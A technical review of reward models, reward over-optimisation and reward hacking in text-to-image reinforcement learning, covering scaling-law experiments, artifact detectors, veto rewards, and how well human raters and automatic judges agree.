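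*CAST* (2026) instead uses the variation in rewards to measure how well a reward separates images. It scored 307,772 images from four strong generators. The standard deviation was less than 5% of the average for PickScore, and between 18% and 23% for GenEval 2, which checks each part of a prompt. *CAST* concludes that preference models are ineffective for comparing such images during training. These percentages don't establish that, because adding a constant to every PickScore would change its percentage without changing any comparison between images. They also mix differences between prompts with differences between images for the same prompt, and only the latter guide an optimiser that compares images within groups.

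Bai and colleagues measured the spread within groups, which avoids that problem. After 300 training steps, it had fallen by 14.9% with their reward model and by 50.5% with EditScore-72B. The two runs ended with almost identical editing scores, so the greater remaining variance had not yet produced a better generator, though it might have led to more progress later. Testing the claim about reward hacking directly would require measuring the variety of the images and having people compare images from early and late in training.

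### More votes behind a combined reward

Reward models also differ in how much human data they learn from. Ban and colleagues varied the number of votes behind a preference model that forms one part of a combined reward. The other two parts are checklists, which a vision-language model answers for each image:

- The faithfulness score is the share of yes/no questions about the prompt that the image passes. The prompts have 18 questions each on average. If the image contains no dogs, the question about their colour also counts as failed.
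- The constraint score checks for unwanted additions. It applies only to prompts that another model has classified as strict, which is about 3,100 of the 10,000 training prompts.

They rescale each part by subtracting its average over the current batch and dividing by its standard deviation. The three parts then have equal weight:

reward = preference + faithfulness + g × constraint

Here g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. A later version adds safeguards against reward hacking.

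With FLUX.2-dev as the base model and DiffusionNFT as the optimiser in every run, the choice of reward determined whether training made the generator better or worse. Training on the faithfulness score alone gave a win rate of 0.366 over the base model, and training on the preference model alone gave 0.507. Combining the two gave 0.589, and adding the constraint score for strict prompts raised this to 0.642. Applying the constraint score to every prompt instead gave 0.605.

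For the experiment on votes, Ban and colleagues saved the preference model at four points during its training. They then ran the same generator training with each version.

| Votes seen by the preference model | Approximate number of updates to the preference model | Generator's win rate over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 0.611 |
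| 5.6 million | 5,500 | 0.642 |

The win rates come from an automatic judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the last win rate is 0.617 to 0.666. If the others are about as uncertain, the rise from 10,000 to 100,000 votes is clear, the next change is indistinguishable from zero, and the last change is borderline. The intervals cover variation from the choice of prompts but not from chance in training, and Ban and colleagues used a single random seed. They also reported the best of five saved generators for each run, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts, which makes all the win rates somewhat too high.

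The experiment also doesn't separate the number of votes from the amount of training. The preference model processed about 1,000 votes per update, so the version with 10,000 votes had received only about ten updates. A model that went through the same 10,000 votes many times might have done better. A developer deciding whether to buy more votes would need to compare preference models that were each fully trained on their own set. Measuring each version's accuracy would also show whether the gain comes from better prediction of votes.

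### When the best reward model depends on the generator or the judge

*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine reward models on inpainting (filling in a missing part of an image). Each reward model picked the best and worst of 16 candidates, and the researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. They also trained on random pairs to check how much of any gain came from the training alone, and found no improvement.

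GPT-4 then scored the results out of 100. For the inpainting model BrushNet, PickScore raised the score from 79.4 to 82.7, while HPSv2 raised it only to 79.9. For FLUX.1 Fill, which started at 83.9, the order reversed, with HPSv2 reaching 84.7 and PickScore 84.2. That half-point difference is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations, but a second benchmark showed the same reversal, with a gap of 1.1 points.

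Yuan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kinds of images each reward model scores highly. HPSv2 favours bright, detailed and vivid images, while PickScore favours plainer ones. BrushNet's images are already vivid, so training with HPSv2 makes them too vivid, whereas FLUX.1 Fill's plainer images benefit from it. If this is right, a reward model's value depends partly on what the generator lacks, so no accuracy score measured without that generator can predict it.

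The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. Ban and colleagues replaced their own preference model with PickScore and left the rest of the combined reward unchanged. The table gives each trained model's win rate over the base model under two automatic judges, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Preference part of the reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Arena votes | 0.642 (0.617–0.666) | 0.561 (0.539–0.584) |
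| PickScore | 0.581 (0.554–0.607) | 0.611 (0.587–0.634) |

The model trained on millions of recent votes is clearly the better reward when Gemini is the judge, but PickScore, a much smaller model from 2023, is better when GPT-5.4 is the judge. Neither pair of intervals overlaps, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Gemini was also used to select which saved generators to evaluate, which may have favoured its own ranking. The gain of 0.035 from increasing the votes from 100,000 to 5.6 million is smaller than the differences in this table, and it was measured only with Gemini as the judge.

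## Measurements of what happens when optimisation goes too far

To find the point at which training stops helping, researchers train a generator on one reward, save copies along the way and score each copy on measures not used in training. Comparing only finished generators can miss this point. The training reward usually keeps rising. If the other measures rise with it and then fall, training has probably continued past the best stopping point.

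Human judgement would be the best outside measure, but a reliable curve requires many labels at each of many points, so several studies use a substitute.

### Gold-reward experiments on language models

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a language reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by choosing the higher-scoring one in each. They held back a tenth of the pairs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold reward. Because the gold model supplied every label, careless labellers and differences in taste cannot explain a gap between the gold reward and the smaller model's score.

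The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Two formulas fit the gold curves well:

best-of-N selection: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α sets how fast the gain rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors start to reduce it. For best-of-N selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 would give a gain of 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot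 hold at the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so over-optimisation set in more slowly. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat guessing. In Gao and colleagues' setting, four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. This result is relevant to Ban and colleagues' experiment, which varied the number of votes behind a preference model without separating the effect of votes from that of training time.

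The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

These curves don't capture failures that arise when people's labels differ from what they really want. Optimisation can then go wrong even if the reward model predicts the labels perfectly. Gao and colleagues could not measure this because the labels in their experiment were correct by definition.

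### How much a given number of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve:

gold gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The limit from K resembles best-of-N selection, where the best of N draws lies at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so no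 method can do better than pick the best of those 2pM.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7, so increasing the KL divergence beyond 8.7 cannot raise the limit on the gain. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit by only about 12%. The formula levels off instead of falling because it describes the best possible use of the labels, but a real optimiser that keeps going can still reduce the gain.

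Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold gain from best-of-N selection, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm, 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line. Returns therefore diminish steeply as M grows, but the data barely distinguish between the two logarithmic forms.

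The number of prompts also rose with M, from two to 1,000, because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts. The tests used selection and reweighting of sampled answers, not a language model trained against the rewards.

### Image generators scored by other reward models

An equivalent study of images would use a strong reward model to label image pairs, train weaker reward models on those labels and track the strong model's score during optimisation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, came close to this with Stable Diffusion v1.4, but used existing reward models for the independent scores. They trained against the LAION aesthetics predictor and scored the images with ImageReward, trained against HPSv2 and scored with PickScore, and trained against PickScore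 and scored with HPSv2.

This design takes fewer resources, but its results are harder to interpret. A gold model's scores are correct by definition, whereas ImageReward makes errors, so a drop in its score may only mean that two imperfect models score images differently. A rise can also mislead. PickScore and HPSv2 both build on CLIP and may share flaws, and a generator that exploits a shared flaw would raise both scores.

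Zhang and colleagues plotted the outside score against the training reward rather than against the number of training steps. Comparing by steps makes a slow optimiser look safe simply because it has gained less reward. When they raised the number of updates in DDPO from 2 to 100 per round, it learned faster but had worse outside scores at the same training reward, so the damage depends on more than the amount of reward gained.

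Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on the CLIP score alone and report figures for it in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. ICT is another measure related to how well an image matches its prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preference.

| Change from the base model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score (training reward) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
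| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Almost half of the rise in the CLIP score came before step 200, while the preference scores hardly fell. After step 300, the CLIP score rose little further and HP dropped sharply. The sizes of these percentages depend on each score's scale, so only their signs and timing can be compared between rows.

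Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone and used an automatic judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to compare its images with the base model's during training. The generator trained on their Arena reward model was at best about level with the base model overall, while the one trained on PickScore had a win rate below 50% at the first check. Both lost to the base model on faithfulness to the prompt, by a growing margin, although the Arena-trained generator remained competitive on aesthetics. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the reward being a single score, which lets an image's attractiveness make up for missing content.

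### What DDPO's generators did for reward

Outside scores can reveal a problem, and looking at the images often shows what it is. Black and colleagues describe several failures of generators they trained with DDPO.

After enough training with a reward for large files, the generator's pictures lost all recognisable content and turned into fine-grained noise. This reward has no errors to exploit, so over-optimisation can happen even with an accurate reward if it differs from what people want.

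Another experiment used prompts that asked for a specific number of animals, and rewarded images according to how a vision-language model described them. The generator learned to write something like the number on the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles below the garbled words "sixx ttutttas", which the vision-language model read as six.

The change was subtler when the prompts described animals doing human activities. The images matched their prompts better, but nearly all became more cartoonish. Black and colleagues suggest either that the original training data shows such scenes mostly as cartoons, or that the vision-language model recognises simple drawings more easily. Only the second explanation involves a weakness in the reward.

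Black and colleagues also report one measured curve, from a comparison with DPOK that used ImageReward as the reward on four prompts. For "four wolves in the park", the LAION aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward queries. The images at 20,000 queries still looked good, and Black and colleagues call the over-optimisation neither severe nor unreasonably fast. An average over the four prompts could have hidden the drop. The evidence is weak because it covers only one prompt and one score that was not used as the reward. It is weaker still if the error that Kevin Black later found in the study's aesthetic scores also affected this curve.

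### One generator, four rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* compares the side effects of different rewards more systematically. It uses Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator (one that builds an image piece by piece), so the results may not carry over exactly to diffusion models.

The researchers trained Janus-Pro separately on four rewards:

- HPSv2, which predicts human preference.
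- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

The researchers trained for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight scores throughout. The curves for HPSv2 stop at step 1,200 because its scores collapsed soon afterwards.

Each reward improved its own family of measures. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic score but lowered both measures of whether the image matched the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM improved prompt matching but lowered scores for preference, aesthetics and technical quality. PickScore, VQAScore and a general-purpose score called UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier but smaller gains.

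The generated images are consistent with these curves. HPSv2 led to vivid, oversaturated scenes, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain compositions centred on the requested objects. Under all four rewards, the generator also produced malformed structures, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To test whether the reward models could detect such faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. In each pair, both images had the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts. A tie counted as half correct.

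| Reward model | Scored the clean image higher | Tie | Scored the flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, chance can move an accuracy by about seven points, so HPSv2's 53% is no better than guessing. The aesthetics predictor tended to score the flawed image higher. Grounding DINO and ORM were right about three times in four when they scored the two images differently, but they gave most pairs equal scores, which do not steer an optimiser away from artifacts.

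ArtifactReward, the researchers' own detector, uses a vision-language model to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no". A program repeatedly rewrote the question to separate clean images from flawed ones in a set of about 200 labelled examples. The study does not state whether these examples were separate from the 202 test pairs, so the 80% figure may be too high.

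The results on finished images are less clear than the curves suggest. The researchers also tested two sizes of Janus-Pro on the world-knowledge benchmark WISE, using GPT-4o to judge realism.

| Training reward | Realism, 1 billion parameters | With ArtifactReward added | Realism, 7 billion parameters | With ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
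| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Training on HPSv2, the reward that could not detect artifacts, raised the smaller model's realism from 0.355 to 0.452 but lowered the larger model's from 0.547 to 0.475. One likely reason is that the smaller model started out so poor that general improvements outweighed the new flaws, whereas the larger model started out better, so the flaws outweighed the improvements. GPT-4o may also overlook artifacts, as the reward models do.

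The smaller model's prompt-consistency score also rose, from 0.242 to 0.296, even though the two prompt-matching rewards had fallen during training. A decline in an outside reward is therefore a reason to look more closely at the images, but it doesn't prove that they got worse. On a different benchmark, EvalAlign, the HPSv2-trained model scored slightly below the base model for faithfulness to reality, at 0.757 against 0.764.

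### KL penalties and early stopping

Even the KL-penalised optimum amplifies errors in the reward as strongly as real differences in quality, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' measurements. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the language model's score on the small reward model but not its gold reward, so it acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

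The evidence on images is also discouraging, but limited. Zhang and colleagues' optimiser uses a small extra network, the critic, to estimate a reward for every denoising step. They compared a KL penalty with their own remedy, which periodically resets the critic's active neurons to random values. At the same aesthetic score, the resets preserved the ImageReward score better than the KL penalty did. Resetting the inactive neurons instead made over-optimisation worse. The comparison used one training reward and one outside score, so it doesn't establish that resets generally work better.

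Early stopping needs no change to the optimiser, but someone has to know when to stop. Black and colleagues inspected the saved copies of each generator and chose the last one before the images began to deteriorate. Their example pictures look good for that reason, and running the optimiser for longer would produce worse ones. Reward variance is too ambiguous to replace this inspection. An outside score can help decide when to stop, but a fair final evaluation then needs a different measure, because the score was used to select the generator.

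Ba and colleagues automate the inspection with a vision-language model that has learned from examples of mild failures to detect early signs of damage. When it detects them, the system removes the reward responsible and restores an earlier copy of the generator.

Stopping early also cannot fix a reward that hardly helps in the first place, such as the Arena preference reward when Ban and colleagues used it alone.

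### Combining and correcting rewards

Combining rewards works when their errors differ, because a trick that raises one score lowers another, but it does not help with errors the rewards share. In the Janus-Pro experiments, none of the four training rewards, including the combination, meaningfully raised the ArtifactReward score.

An average over several rewards can also hide damage to individual images. Ba and colleagues count the share of images that beat the baseline on every reward at once, and the share that lose on every reward. Their method beat the baseline on two rewards at once for 48.0% of images and on four at once for 17.1%. Chance alone would give 25% and 6% if the rewards were independent, but real rewards are correlated, so the shares expected by chance are higher. People preferred the method's images in nearly 80% of comparisons.

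Ba and colleagues blame reward hacking partly on the use of a single target for all prompts, because some prompts allow much higher rewards than others. Their method sets a separate target for each prompt, based on the best images the generator has made for it. Their diagnosis is less convincing than their results, because the loss they criticise subtracts the reward from a constant target, and the constant does not affect the gradient.

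Another approach is to correct the reward model before training. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, found that over-optimisation was most noticeable with rewards that agreed poorly with people's judgements. Their correction compares an image's reward under its own prompt with its rewards under similar prompts with different meanings. If the prompt is "two dogs" and an image scores almost as well for "three dogs", its corrected reward is low. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of formula for the prompt-classification term in their training, but here it is the reward itself.

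Kim and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen good image outscores a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt. For PickScore, the correction raised this rate from 76.4% to 78.0%, and combining it with ImageReward raised the rate to 82.2%. With random alternative prompts, the rate dropped to 64.1%, so the correction depends on the choice of prompts. Images from Stable Diffusion v2.1 trained with the corrected reward won twice as many human comparisons on prompt matching as images from training with the uncorrected rewards. This supports correcting the reward, although the gain could come from better guidance throughout training as well as from less over-optimisation.

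### Artifact detectors and the veto

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism on WISE in every setting in the table, by 0.06 to 0.19. It often lowered the aesthetic score, as one would expect if the images became less garish. On a second benchmark, the gains in perceived quality were much smaller, and the larger model trained on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO did slightly worse with ArtifactReward added. All the judges in these tests were AI models, so people would need to inspect the images to confirm that the artifacts had disappeared and that the generator had not just learned to make ones ArtifactReward misses.

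Because of that risk, Ban and colleagues used detectors differently. They first examined 205 failures of their best generator and found two recurring problems. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made photographic images when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. These problems appeared even though training included a weak KL penalty.

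Each problem has its own detector. The text detector uses a single image. The style detector compares the image with one the base model made for the same prompt, because style drift is hard to detect from one image. Each detector applies only to prompts where the fault would conflict with the request.

The obvious way to use a detector is to add its verdict to the reward. But an image with no text at all passes the text detector, so the generator could earn reward by leaving text out of a shop sign. Ban and colleagues instead use the detector as a veto:

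safe preference = preference − v × max(preference, 0)

Here v is 1 if a detector finds a known exploit and 0 otherwise, and the preference reward is measured relative to its average. Suppose the prompt asks for a storybook illustration. A flagged photographic image with a preference reward of 1.2 drops to 0, so it now ranks below an illustration that keeps its reward of 0.5. A flagged photographic image with a reward of −0.9 stays at −0.9. The veto can only cancel a positive preference reward, so passing the detector never adds to an image's reward.

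| Use of the detectors | Win rate over the base model (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.617–0.666 |
| Added to the reward | 0.526 | 0.499–0.553 |
| Veto | 0.635 | 0.609–0.660 |
| Veto applied to every prompt | 0.559 | 0.533–0.586 |

The veto was clearly better than adding the detectors to the reward, and the same was true with GPT-5.4 as the judge and with PickScore as the preference reward. But the veto did not beat the version without detectors. The difference between 0.635 and 0.642 is well within the margin of error, and each version had only one training run.

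The veto changed which comparisons the generator won. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, against 3% without detectors, and faithfulness to the prompt for 16%, against 9%. The generator also lost clearly to the base model on more prompts, 234 of 1,000 against 204 without detectors, and only 92 prompts were clear losses in both cases. So the detectors probably reduced the problems they targeted but made the images worse in other ways. Counting garbled text and unwanted photographic images before and after adding the detectors would test this more directly than a win rate does.

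Ban and colleagues averaged the changes that training had made to the two generators' weights, because the generators failed on different prompts. The averaged generator had a win rate of 0.660, which is within the margin of error of 0.642. Averaging helped more when PickScore was the preference reward. The win rate was then 0.626, compared with 0.581 without detectors and 0.571 with the veto.

A detector can only catch an exploit that someone has already noticed. Collecting new labels on the generator's latest images and retraining the reward model could also catch unfamiliar ones. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, then:

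gold gain = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

With invented values of α = 0.5, β = 0.15 and d = 5, one stage gives a gain of 1.3 and four stages give 2.3. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption over repeated rounds of labelling.

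## Evaluation of the finished generator by people and automatic judges

An automatic judge produced the win rates for the veto and the averaged generator. A sound test of whether people prefer the finished generator is a blind comparison on prompts it did not see in training, with several people judging each pair of images separately on prompt match and image quality. The test also needs error bars and at least one measure that was not used as a reward.

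### Human comparisons that others can repeat

Many published evaluations of image generators use no human judges or omit details of how the judging was done. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers. Seventeen used only automatic measures. Of the 20 that used human judges, only four gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported how well the judges agreed.

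The researchers then tested how much the wording of the questions matters, using 100 images from Stable Diffusion and 100 real photographs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With general labels on a five-point scale, alpha was 0.18 for fidelity and 0.07 for match to the prompt. With more concrete questions and labels, such as whether the image looked AI-generated or real, alpha rose to 0.39 and 0.26.

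The choice of raters had a large effect too. Raters selected only for their age and their record on the platform took a median of 12 seconds per task, and their alpha for fidelity was 0.11. They rated the photographs 0.97 points above Stable Diffusion's images. Raters the platform classed as top performers took 25 seconds, reached an alpha of 0.53 and rated the photographs 1.93 points higher. Careless raters can therefore hide half of a real difference, which might be enough to hide a modest improvement completely.

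An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between more prompts and more raters. If quality varies between prompts with variance V_p, and ratings of the same image vary with variance V_r, the average over n prompts with m ratings each has this variance:

variance of the average = V_p/n + V_r/(n × m)

Suppose both variances are 1 and the budget covers 300 ratings. Three ratings on each of 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.12, and one rating on each of 300 prompts gives 0.08. The money is better spent on more prompts, although measuring agreement requires some repeated ratings. Otani and colleagues needed more than 100 prompts to rank four generators consistently, but elsewhere in the paper they give the number as 500.

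Some newer studies follow stricter procedures. For *KnowVis* (2026), annotators trained on examples, discussed their disagreements in a pilot round and had to pass a test. Three of them then rated each image without seeing one another's scores, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.72. Part of this agreement may come from the test, which admitted only people who matched the reference answers. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025) cites the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) recommendation of 15 raters per item. It used fewer to limit the expense of a dataset that had already cost about $150,000, with an average of at least 12 for test items and three for training items.

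*DynT2I-Eval* (2026) has raters judge one dimension at a time to separate prompt match from quality. When rating prompt match, they use a checklist and are told to ignore style. *Alchemist* (2025) takes the majority vote of three trained assessors on each of four criteria, and uses a binomial test to check whether the two generators could be equally good. With 200 untied prompts, a generator needs at least 115 wins for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Testing four criteria separately makes a false positive more likely. If the criteria were independent, two equally good generators would differ significantly on at least one of them 19% of the time.

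### Live votes on FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4

Ban and colleagues put their finished generators to a blind vote on Arena. The site converts votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / [1 + 10^(−gap/400)]

The rating of FLUX.2-dev rose from 1132.8 ± 14 to 1202 ± 13 after tuning. Both versions used the same number of denoising steps, guidance strength and resolution, so these settings can't explain the gain. A gap of 69 points corresponds to a win rate of about 60% for the tuned version against the original.

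If the ± figures are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the gap has a margin of √(14² + 13²), or 19 points, and the win rate is between 57% and 62%. If they are standard errors, the range widens to between 55% and 65%. Both ranges exclude 50%, so the improvement is clear either way. The exact win rate is less certain because it is estimated with the formula from votes comparing each version with other generators on the site.

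For Ideogram 4, the rating rose from 1204 ± 4 to 1224 ± 13. If the ± figures are 95% intervals, the two ranges just miss overlapping, since the first ends at 1208 and the second starts at about 1211. The gain is then 19.5 points with a margin of about 14, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%, with a range from 51% to 55%. If the ± figures are standard errors, the gain is indistinguishable from zero. More votes would narrow the uncertainty. With 95% intervals and evenly matched opponents, ±13 corresponds to roughly 2,700 votes and ±4 to about 29,000.

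Ban and all five co-authors work for Arena Intelligence, the company that runs the site. Blind voting stops users from favouring the company's generator, but an independent group would be more neutral in deciding which versions to test and when to stop collecting votes.

The test also draws on the same population as the training data, because Arena users supplied both the reward model's votes and the training prompts. If those users like dramatic lighting more than other people do, the generator will learn to produce it and the site's voters will favor it. The live ratings are good evidence of what Arena users prefer, but professional designers, for example, might choose differently.

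### Two automatic judges and the live vote

Before the live test, Ban and colleagues had two automatic judges compare each tuned generator with its base model on 1,000 prompts. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders. A generator got full credit for winning both times and half credit if the verdict changed with the order. The table compares these win rates with those implied by the live ratings, assuming the live versions were the ones trained with the Arena reward model. The ranges are 95% intervals.

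| Tuned generator | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Implied by live votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 66.0% (63.5–68.3%) | 57.2% (54.9–59.5%) | 60% (57–62%) |
| Ideogram 4 | 55.3% | 62.3% | 53% (51–55%) |

Gemini gave the tuned FLUX.2-dev a higher win rate than GPT-5.4 did, while GPT-5.4 gave the tuned Ideogram 4 a higher win rate than Gemini did. The live vote was closer to the lower figure in both cases, so neither judge consistently matches the vote better. A fixed correction, such as subtracting six points from Gemini's win rates, would not work for both generators.

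The judges can even disagree about whether training helped. Ban and colleagues also trained Ideogram 4 with an earlier recipe that used only preference, faithfulness and text-rendering rewards. This version's win rate over the base model was 40.1% with Gemini as the judge and 57.9% with GPT-5.4. A developer who used only one of these judges would have confidently drawn a conclusion that the other contradicted.

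The live and automatic figures measure slightly different things. The 1,000 prompts were filtered for detailed descriptions in fluent English, while Arena users can type anything. Careless voting also pulls live win rates towards 50%. If one vote in five were random, a measured win rate of 60% would correspond to 62.5% among the remaining votes.

### The bias from choosing the best copy

The tuned FLUX.2-dev is an average of two generators, each of which was the best of five saved copies on the 1,000 prompts used for reporting. Selecting copies this way biases their results upward. If the five copies are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest result is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, or about 1.4 percentage points with the standard error of about 1.2 points here. The bias is probably smaller because all five copies faced the same prompts, which makes their errors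 similar. The averaged generator inherits part of this bias.

The live vote mostly avoids this problem because new users brought new prompts after the researchers had chosen the copies. However, the researchers put two tuned versions of FLUX.2-dev on the site, and the headline result uses the higher of the two ratings. The averaged version reached 1202.1 and the version without averaging reached 1190.3. If the two were equally good, picking the higher rating would raise the headline result by about four points on average. The 12-point difference is also too small to show that averaging helped.

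Ban and colleagues ran another check on 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2 that they had not used for training or for choosing copies. The averaged generator's win rate was 60.1%, down from 66.0%. Selection bias is too small to explain the drop. Ban and colleagues suggest that these prompts are simpler and leave less room for improvement in faithfulness. The versions with and without the veto tied at 56.3% on these prompts.

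### How often automatic judges agree with people

UniGenBench, a benchmark of 600 prompts, breaks each prompt into specific requirements and asks a vision-language model whether the image meets them. Its creators, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, checked the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 400 of these questions. Five people answered each question, and the majority answer counted as correct. The judge was right 83% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66:

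κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.66 with 83% accuracy implies 50% chance agreement, so the judge was about two thirds of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy.

The annotators agreed with one another 92% of the time. If this is the agreement between pairs of people, the formulas for agreement studies imply that one person would match the correct answer 92% to 96% of the time. The judge would then have made two to four times as many errors as a person. Its accuracy ranged from 90% on style to 79% on logical reasoning and on prompts that combine several concepts. With about 40 questions per category, most of these differences could be due to chance.

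A judge with 83% accuracy can still rank generators correctly. If a generator meets a share s of the requirements and the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, the measured score is:

measured score = 0.83 × s + 0.17 × (1 − s)

True scores of 60% and 70% are measured as 56.6% and 63.2%, which keeps the order but shrinks the gap from ten points to 6.6. The ranking is reliable only if the judge has the same error rates on both generators. Suppose that training teaches a generator to make failures that look like successes, so that the judge accepts 30% of its failures instead of 17%. A true score of 60% would then be measured as 61.8% instead of 56.6%, a false gain of about five points.

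*UniGenBench++* (2025), an extended version of the benchmark, classifies 168 disagreements between Gemini and people. Of these, 53.0% concerned relations or combinations of objects, and 21.4% concerned borderline visual evidence. So the judge is least reliable on the kinds of prompts that many generators also handle poorly.

The way a judge model is questioned can matter as much as the choice of model. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports that its automatic evaluation agreed with the majority of three people on 348 of 365 questions, or 95.3%. On 117 questions that need specific visual evidence, agreement was only 68.4% when the model was asked directly, without first grounding its answer in the image.

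Scoring the same images with a different judge is a quick way to see which conclusions depend on the choice of judge. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests images built from several reference pictures, kept the generated images and checklists but replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4. The top three generators were the same under both judges, but three lower-ranked ones changed places. The versions of a generator before and after alignment are often as close in quality as neighbours in such a ranking, so evaluators can expect judges to disagree more about them than about products of very different quality.

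### Benchmarks that become rewards

*GenEval* (2023) found that its detector-based verdicts agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while annotators agreed with one another on 88%. Those images came from generators that had not been trained to satisfy the detector. Developers now use GenEval as a reward, and the 83% may not apply to generators trained this way. Checking would require repeating the human study on their images.

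Before reward models were common, the CLIP score had already become unreliable for judging generators trained with CLIP. Otani and colleagues tested LAFITE, a generator whose training included a CLIP-based objective. Its images got a CLIP score of 0.82, while real photographs with their own captions got 0.76. But when people rated how well the images matched their captions, LAFITE got 3.73 out of 5 and the photographs got 4.78.

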